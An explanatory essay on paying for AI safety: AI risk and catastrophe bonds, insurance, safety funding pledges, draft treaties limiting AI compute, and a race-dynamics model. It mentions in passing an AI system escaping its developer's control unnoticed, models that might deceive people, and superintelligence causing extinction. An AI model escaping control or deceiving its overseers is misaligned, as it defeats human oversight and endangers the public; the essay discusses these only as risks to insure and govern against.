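Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini proposed a related security, the AI risk bond, in 2026. It is meant for harm from current AI systems, such as confident false statements in settings where accuracy matters. They don't specify which events should trigger a payout, because they think nobody can foresee every way an AI system might misbehave. Each developer would write its own trigger, accredited auditors would rate it, and investors would decide what return to demand.

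Their model has a typical investor who chooses between a safe asset and the bond. A dollar in the safe asset becomes *r* dollars. A dollar in the bond becomes *R* dollars, or nothing if the trigger is met. The AI system's effect on the world is a number *Z*, which is negative if the effect is harmful, and the bond fails if *Z* is at or below a threshold τ. The investor believes that *Z* follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and spread *s*, so the chance of failure is

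*p* = 1 / (1 + exp((μ − τ)/*s*))

The investor dislikes risk to a degree *a*, and values wealth *w* at 1 − exp(−*aw*). In a competitive market, *R* settles where the bond and the safe asset are equally attractive:

*R* = (1/*a*) × ln[(1 − *p*) / (exp(−*ar*) − *p*)]

If the safe asset earns 4 percent and *a* is 2, the bond has to pay 7.7 percentage points more than the safe asset when the chance of failure is 2 percent, and 17.3 points more when it is 4 percent. If the chance of failure is above about 12.5 percent, no return is high enough to attract the investor.

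A developer can reduce *p* by making its system safer, which raises μ. It can also disclose more about how the system works, which makes investors less uncertain and so reduces *s*. Both steps lower the return it has to offer, as Papyshev and colleagues intend.

But the developer can also reduce *p* by choosing a more extreme τ. Investors are less likely to lose money on a bond that pays out after a thousand deaths than on one that pays out after ten. In the example, a developer that narrowed its trigger until the chance of a payout fell from 4 to 2 percent would save 9.6 points a year, as much as it would by halving the risk itself. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand more for a trigger that is too narrow, but their formula implies that investors would accept less. Only vague triggers should cost more, since investors could lose money in a dispute over what they mean. Somebody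 would have to set a minimum standard for triggers to protect victims, but the design leaves this to the market.

The model also takes the developer's safety as given. It shows that a safer developer can borrow at a lower rate, but not how much a developer would improve its safety to get that rate.

### Why nobody has issued one

No developer is known to have issued either kind of bond by early December 2026. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, attribute this to the lack of a measured trigger that both sides accept. They study failures of AI models that many businesses use at once. A provider might withdraw a faulty model before customers lost much, or the model might keep running and give thousands of them bad answers without anyone noticing, so an outage or a withdrawal is a poor guide to the damage. They compare six ways to cover such failures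 and expect bonds to appear fifth, ahead of only a government guarantee.

Financial firms have found triggers for some other man-made disasters. Willard (2026), in *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*, describes insurance for cloud computing failures that pays out when a measured event occurs. Evans (2026), in *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US terrorism risk*, reports on a bond that gives the insurer AXA XL $67.5 million of protection. Customers notice when a cloud service stops, and a terrorist attack is usually public. But if an AI system escaped its developer's control, the developer might be the only one who knew, and would have to decide whether to report it.

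The closest existing product is the catastrophe bond for cyberattacks. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the investment manager Man Group judged that existing bonds should withstand the turmoil around Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. According to Artemis's summary, Man Group thinks so because the bonds count each event separately and pay only above a high level of loss. Those terms reassure investors, but the bonds might pay nothing if AI caused a thousand medium-sized attacks instead of one huge one.

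Sales of cyber bonds have also stalled. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported in September that no new ones had appeared that year in the main market for large investors. A specialist at the risk-modelling firm CyberCube described AI as a factor for the future.

### Losses in a falling market

An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also make AI companies' shares fall. Many investors already depend on those shares. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the top AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A pension fund that held these shares and AI catastrophe bonds could lose heavily on both at once.

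Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of bonds that pay a coupon of $12 million a year, and bets $50 million on a fall in AI shares. If a disaster halves the share price, the bet earns $25 million, which covers a quarter of the loss on the bonds. But if the shares rise 20 percent in an ordinary year, the bet loses $10 million, which is most of the coupon. Investors would ask for a higher coupon to make up for this, so the developers' $50 million would buy less cover.

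### The safety index and the record of cyber insurance

The bonds' effect on AI safety depends mostly on whether the index can distinguish careful developers from careless ones. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), cyber insurers largely failed at the same task. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in the hope that insurers would reward good computer security with lower premiums. Most insurers instead came to base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They sent out long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then took insurers by surprise.

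Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be even harder to price. Companies have little reason to report harm, data quickly goes out of date, and few insurers have the expertise to test AI systems. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer the government to directly require audits and reports of harm.

Other writers are more positive about insurers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links insurers' worries in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. But this doesn't address Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that the cyber insurance market grew without doing much for security. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s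 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers still can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

A stronger reply is that a bond for AI developers would have very few issuers. An insurer with thousands of customers can't afford to test each one thoroughly, but auditors could spend months at each of five developers. Even then, a $2 million audit would cost a fifth of a $10 million premium. Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the large developers, covering only catastrophes and ideally owned by them as a mutual. Insurers have succeeded with similar arrangements before. Trout and colleagues cite a mutual that helps American nuclear operators police each other.

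Some of these proposals come from people with a financial interest in them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk. Reti is co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers.

Developers would also try to raise their scores with as little effort as possible. If the index gave points for a written emergency plan, every developer would write one, and the plans would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Auditors could change their tests often and keep some of them secret, but this would make the scores harder for investors to check. Auditors chosen and paid by developers also have a reason to be generous, as credit rating agencies do. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation.

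Trout and colleagues conclude that catastrophe bonds can't replace safety standards and audits, because investors need both to price the bonds. Much of the safety benefit that Reti and Weil expect would therefore come from the audits, which a government could require without any bond.

### Harm that no payout can repair

A payout can fund the rebuilding of a power station but can't undo a pandemic that somebody started with the help of AI. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to receive a payout. The coupon would also barely reflect the risk of such outcomes, because investors can lose only their principal. Suppose two developers each have a 2 percent chance of triggering their bonds, but one in a hundred of the second developer's triggers would lead to extinction. Investors would charge both developers the same coupon.

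Trout replies that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of larger ones, to the extent that they share causes. Better security at a developer, for example, would make it harder to steal a model for either a small attack or a devastating one. The reply is weaker for dangers that appear only in more capable systems, since investors would have no smaller accidents to learn from. For disasters that no private insurer can cover, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. This would in effect be a tax, and the government could spend the money on safety.

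### Would a cheaper coupon add to safety spending?

Suppose a developer has $100 million of cover, and better safety practices would lower its coupon from 14 to 10 percent, saving it $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. If a developer spends $200 million, the saving is 2 percent of its safety and compliance spending. Any measure that cost more than $4 million a year would still need some other justification, and even a perfectly safe developer could save no more than the $14 million it was paying.

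Some of the discount would probably also reward work developers would have done anyway. If a developer had already planned to hire more security staff, the lower coupon would increase its profits without making anybody safer. Chile's and Uruguay's bonds have the same additionality problem, although the index could at least keep rewarding improvements after a developer had met a fixed target.

A much larger bond would give developers a real incentive. On $20 billion of cover, the same four-point reduction would save $800 million a year, but the bond would cost the developer at least $2 billion a year. The developer might also struggle to find enough investors. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. These bonds are expensive because investors must put up every dollar in advance, whereas an insurer can use the same capital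 to back many policies that are unlikely to pay out at the same time.

Reti and Weil think a failed bond sale would be useful too, since it would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they distrusted the trigger or feared a fall in the stock market. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would be very informative, since developers know far more about their systems than investors do.

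They see bonds as one possible part of a larger arrangement for covering damage. In American nuclear power, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry as a whole about the next $13 billion, and the government the rest. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar duty for AI, under which the other leading developers would pay whatever the responsible developer could not.

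If the $5 billion developer in the first example caused its $50 billion accident, four other developers would owe the remaining $45 billion, or $11.25 billion each if split equally. Each would have a strong reason to press its rivals to be careful, and victims could receive far more than a $500 million bond would provide. But a careful developer could go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake, and after a large enough disaster the whole industry might be unable to pay.

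## AI safety spending pledges and draft AI treaties

A catastrophe bond would pay for damage after an AI disaster. The research and inspections that might prevent the disaster need separate funding, which nobody is obliged to provide. Companies, foundations and governments have pledged some of it, and researchers have drafted treaties that would restrict AI development while safety research catches up.

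### What foundations, governments and companies spend

Eleven funders gave about $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or make grants. Many of the figures are guesses. For example, the 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The totals also include some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other.

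Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied $400 million of the 2025 total. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money, so the field's budget depends heavily on their choices.

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven AI safety funders, 2025 | about $550 million | Grants for research, policy work and training |
| The same funders, expected for 2026 | about $1.8 billion | The same, plus the OpenAI Foundation's work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
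| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Money invested in AI companies for any purpose |
| US Defense Department AI contracts, 2026 | up to $90.7 billion | The most the contracts could pay, possibly over several years |

The investment figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the contract figure from Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026). In 2025 the eleven funders gave about 19 cents for every $100 that private investors put into American AI companies.

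The comparison depends on what counts as safety. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit on the list, includes work on the welfare of AI systems, and the OpenAI Foundation includes AI's effects on young people. Counting only research on keeping AI systems under human control would give a much smaller total.

Company spending is even harder to estimate. Reti and Weil's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the leading developers includes the cost of complying with regulations. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $100 million on studying whether its models might deceive people, $400 million on security and filters against misuse, and $1.5 billion on training the models to follow instructions. The developer could truthfully report safety spending of 1, 5 or 20 percent of the total, depending on which of these it counted.

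Governments overtook foundations as funders of AI safety around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of funding and publications in the field. Britain set aside £100 million that year for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Foundations may have regained the lead if the forecasts for 2026 are right. The analysis also puts venture capital in safety start-ups at about $268 million.

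Grants and research attention often go to different topics. Grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, came to about $1 million, and the topic received about 37 times as much scientific attention as one would expect from that sum. AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, so a count of grants misses much of the work.

Some governments have begun to pool their money through the AI Alignment Project. This international coalition, led by the British institute, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, contributed $1 million for four Canadian projects, each eligible for up to $165,000 a year. Canada gains its own expertise from these projects as well as a share of the common benefit, so it has a reason to pay even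 if other countries free ride.

### A third of research budgets and a fifth of OpenAI's computers

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A version of their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, appeared in *Science* in 2024 and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety.

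No leading developer or government appears to have adopted the target. A third of US private investment in 2025 would have been $95 billion, more than 170 times what the eleven funders gave, though investment isn't the same as a research budget. "Safety and ethical use" is also broad enough that a company could have met part of the target by relabelling existing spending, much as Britain reached NATO's spending target by counting war pensions.

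OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. Over four years, it would give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise did not cover computing power OpenAI acquired later. If the company had 100 units in the first year and tripled that every year, to 2,700 in the fourth, the team's 20 units a year would be 2 percent of the four-year total.

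The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20 percent. OpenAI controlled the chips, judged its own compliance and faced no penalty beyond losing some staff and some of its reputation.

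Current spending pledges are mostly yearly plans by foundations. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that $250 million will go to AI safety. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, plans $20 million to $40 million. None of these funders would owe anyone anything if it gave less. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it will have more to spend on safety if OpenAI's business grows quickly.

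### Two draft AI treaties

Instead of pledging money, a company or country could pledge to pause its own AI development, but its rivals would gain ground during the pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, companies elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

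Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's draft agreement would stop work toward superintelligence, potentially for decades.

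*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Companies could keep building larger models, but government AI safety institutes would test them during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure development paused. No government appears to have taken up either draft.

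| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Not stated | Members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| What counts as success | No large model goes ahead with an unacceptable risk | Nobody trains a model above a fixed size or builds superintelligence |
| Who verifies | Safety institutes, private auditors and possibly international inspectors | A joint technical body, plus separate American and Chinese efforts |
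| What a member loses on failure | Not stated | AI chips, trade and possibly the facilities themselves, through military attack |
| Whether it can leave | Not stated | Yes, with 12 months' notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters |

MIRI has published two versions of its draft treaty, which divide the costs differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, has all members pay "using a scale derived from the UN assessment scale". The United States and China together cover about 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. The November 2025 version relies on "assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council", so the United States and China would at first pay all the costs and have full control.

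Neither budget clause requires anyone to fund safety research. The website version allows "voluntary contributions for AI safety research", but the later version doesn't mention them. This is a serious gap, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only after alignment researchers have had years of success. A country could obey the halt and leave others to fund the research needed to end it.

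Most benefits of membership are closed to outsiders. Only members may run large AI facilities, and "Non-Parties are denied such access". MIRI also says members could use the coalition's computers for socially beneficial purposes, and richer members should help poorer ones with the costs. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, as the Nunn–Lugar programme did for Soviet weapons scientists.

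If a member breaks the rules, the Executive Council can require it to give up AI hardware or can call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions" against a country or company, whether or not it is a member, that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

A country that left would lose far more than Canada did by leaving Kyoto. During its 12-month notice period, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. But the leaving country would have to carry out this penalty itself, and Kyoto failed because it relied on countries to do that. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options left out of the draft, such as a switch that would let the United States and China each shut off the other's clusters, or moving the chips to third countries. Those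 would work more like a deposit, because somebody else could take away the asset.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no clause on funding, penalties or withdrawal. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and shared benefits as the most promising ways to attract members but include neither in the treaty. They also describe an earlier design by Robert Trager and colleagues. Under that design, an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, a method close to the Montreal Protocol's.

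### Why a limit on computing power is not enough

Both drafts use computing power to decide which models to control, because training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

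Scholefield and colleagues let the safety institutes set the compute threshold at which regulation starts. The proposals reviewed in their paper set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Their treaty also depends more on the institutes' tests. Slightly rewording a test question can change a model's score considerably, and the British institute has said that such tests can't yet certify a system as safe. An unsure institute would have to decide on weak evidence whether to halt its own country's leading company.

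A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. MIRI's draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so an illegal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost two years. But according to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a given ability level has been falling by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 11 weeks, and after four years in about nine days.

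Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without the restriction, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

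The limit is already less restrictive than it was in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues compared it with the models of the time. If progress has continued at the same rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what then took more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to allow for this, and the treaty's technical body could lower it further.

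### China, defection and hidden data centres

Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can act only by consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block one of an American site. The website version avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council order inspections, but the great powers may be less willing to join on those terms. The November draft relies instead on the United States and China watching each other. Both would receive all the data the technical body collects, could use their spy agencies, and would have inspectors on site who must approve every medium-sized training run.

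Either country could still act alone if it caught the other cheating. But the precedents Scher and colleagues give for such action are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. A strike by the United States or China on a data centre in the other country could start a nuclear war. Each government may therefore doubt that the other would carry out a threat to strike.

Critics also doubt that China's own regulators would enforce a treaty, because they answer to the Communist Party and local officials protect companies that bring growth. During the campaign against smog that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. But international inspectors do visit Chinese civil nuclear plants, even though the national nuclear regulator isn't independent either. An AI treaty could similarly have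 foreign inspectors check chips directly. American companies have just as much reason to evade a limit, and Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

China's interest in complying could also fade. It still struggles to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so access to foreign ones is a strong reason to stay in a treaty. That reason would disappear if Chinese factories caught up. The United States, by contrast, leads now, so it would give up the most by signing.

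MIRI argues that countries outside the agreement couldn't race ahead because they couldn't get the hardware. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Old chips wear out, so a country cut off from new ones would fall further behind each year. The coalition could also ban imports of AI services from non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol banned imports of CFCs from non-members.

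MIRI also cites North Korea as an example of how the world can punish a country that acquires a forbidden technology. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea, which still has its nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty has been useful despite a few failures, but an AI treaty designed on the assumption that a single superintelligence could kill everyone has to work every time.

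The potential gain from superintelligence makes defection harder to deter than in the five-country game, where a country that cheats gains 6 once and then loses 10 a year. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would not worry about losing its partners' cooperation later. MIRI argues that nobody would win, because the superintelligence would kill its makers too. The treaty's stability therefore depends largely on what leaders believe. A leader who expects a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of dominance may decide to gamble, particularly if a rival seems about to do the same.

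Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, and in the meantime they could search vehicles leaving it. Sales records and whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum, could help inspectors find smaller clusters.

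Secret research is much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But a small team with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice. Inspectors will also learn less from interviews as AI systems do more of the research. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before then, because inspectors would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

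### A tax on cooperation between AI companies

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme instead of a treaty. A broker would help AI companies share computers and data, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. The title refers to Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others.

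The proposal builds on a model by D. Tan in which companies race to deploy a powerful AI system worth *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest, but only the leader pays a sunk cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both companies suffer damage *D*. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

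Each company prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. The damage doesn't appear in this condition, because a company suffers it in either position. But the leader expects to come out ahead only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π], which rises with the damage. If *D* is large enough, there is a range of values at which the companies race even though both expect to lose. Kapelko calls this the "Suicide Region", and it exists when

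*D* > *IS*/[(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)]

Suppose the sunk cost is 10, the follower's share is 0.25 and the chance of safe deployment is 80 percent. Harmful racing becomes possible once the damage exceeds 2.5/(0.5 × 0.2), or 25. If the chance of safe deployment is 95 percent, the damage has to exceed 100. The table shows the case where the damage is exactly 100.

| Chance of safe deployment | Companies race if *V* exceeds | Leader breaks even at | Leader's payoff if *V* is 40 | Follower's payoff if *V* is 40 |
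|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 50 | −6 | −12 |
| 95% | 21 | 21 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

At 80 percent, both companies would do better if neither deployed the system, since each would then get 0. But each would rather lose 6 as the leader than 12 as the follower, so they race. At 95 percent, the harmful range disappears.

The more damage an accident could do, the safer the system has to be. If payoffs are measured in billions of dollars and an accident would cost each company $10 trillion, the harmful range disappears only when the chance of safe deployment reaches 99.95 percent. Even this standard is too low for society, because the only harm included in the payoffs is harm to the companies.

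### What the broker would charge

Suppose two companies each have a project worth 20, and sharing computers and data would raise each project's value by 10 percent, for a total gain of 4. If they would have to spend 5 to find what they can usefully share, write the contract and check that both sides keep to it, they won't cooperate. A broker who does this work for a fee of 3 leaves each company 0.5 better off.

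The companies might use the broker once and then deal directly, so Kapelko would exclude any that did. In this example, cheating saves a company 1.5 in fees but costs it 0.5 on every later deal. With one deal a year and no remaining search costs, the company stays honest if it values a gain next year at more than 75 percent of the same gain now.

Cooperation also brings the race closer, because it raises *V*. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra damage a deal can be expected to cause:

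*r* = λe^(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ

Here λ is the speed at which researchers learn to make AI safe, τ is the number of years they have before deployment, *k* is how much a deal multiplies the projects' value, and μ is the projects' normal growth rate. The chance of safe deployment is 1 − e^(−λτ).

With five years of research and an 80 percent chance of safe deployment, λ is about 0.32. If the damage is 100 and projects grow by 20 percent a year, the correct fee is 6.4. But the companies gain only 4 from the deal, so they would refuse, and the research fund would get nothing. Kapelko expects large companies to gain much more than any reasonable fee. In this example, their gain exceeds the fee only if the damage is below about 62, because the fee rises with the damage and the gain does not. Refusing is the right outcome when a deal does more harm than good, but the fund would then be empty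 when the danger was greatest. A lower fee would bring in money by allowing harmful deals.

Even if the broker raises enough money, researchers would have to learn 86 percent faster to increase the chance of safe deployment from 80 to 95 percent in the same five years. Kapelko proves that the fund eventually removes the harmful range if deals keep coming and little enough of the money speeds up AI capabilities. The companies might still start racing before then, so the broker would have to begin early.

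### When safety research speeds up the race

Some research makes AI both safer and more powerful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it more useful, and understanding its inner workings better may help engineers improve it. In Kapelko's model, a share ρ of the fund's money speeds up capabilities and only the rest makes AI safer.

Suppose the fund has an income of 1 a year and needs six years to make deployment safe enough, while the companies will start racing in ten years. If half the money goes to speeding up capabilities instead, safety takes 12 years. If that spending also raises the projects' growth from 10 to 25 percent a year, so that the race starts in four years, a larger fund doesn't help.

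| Fund's yearly income | Share that speeds up capabilities | Years until deployment is safe enough | Years until companies race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | Half | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | Half | 6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Half | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, the fund can win only if less than about 36 percent of its money speeds up capabilities. Above that share, each extra dollar brings the race forward more than the added safety research can make up for. In a stricter version of the model, which properly weights the earlier years of slow research, a large enough fund loses the race if any of its money leaks into capabilities.

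Kapelko's remedy is to fund only projects whose results correlate little with general AI ability. Richard Ren and colleagues developed a way to measure this in 2024, after finding that many supposed safety tests mainly give higher scores to more capable models. But grant-makers have to choose projects before seeing the results, and researchers who want the money would learn to describe their work to fit the criterion. Kapelko concedes that nobody has a settled test for interpretability research, some of which will always advance both safety and capabilities.

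Kapelko replies that foundations and governments don't screen their grants this way at all, so even a weak filter should do no worse than they do. That would be a fair defence of a new foundation, but the broker earns its money from deals that speed up AI companies, and most of those deals would not happen without it. If its filter fails, both the deals and the research they paid for will have sped up the race.
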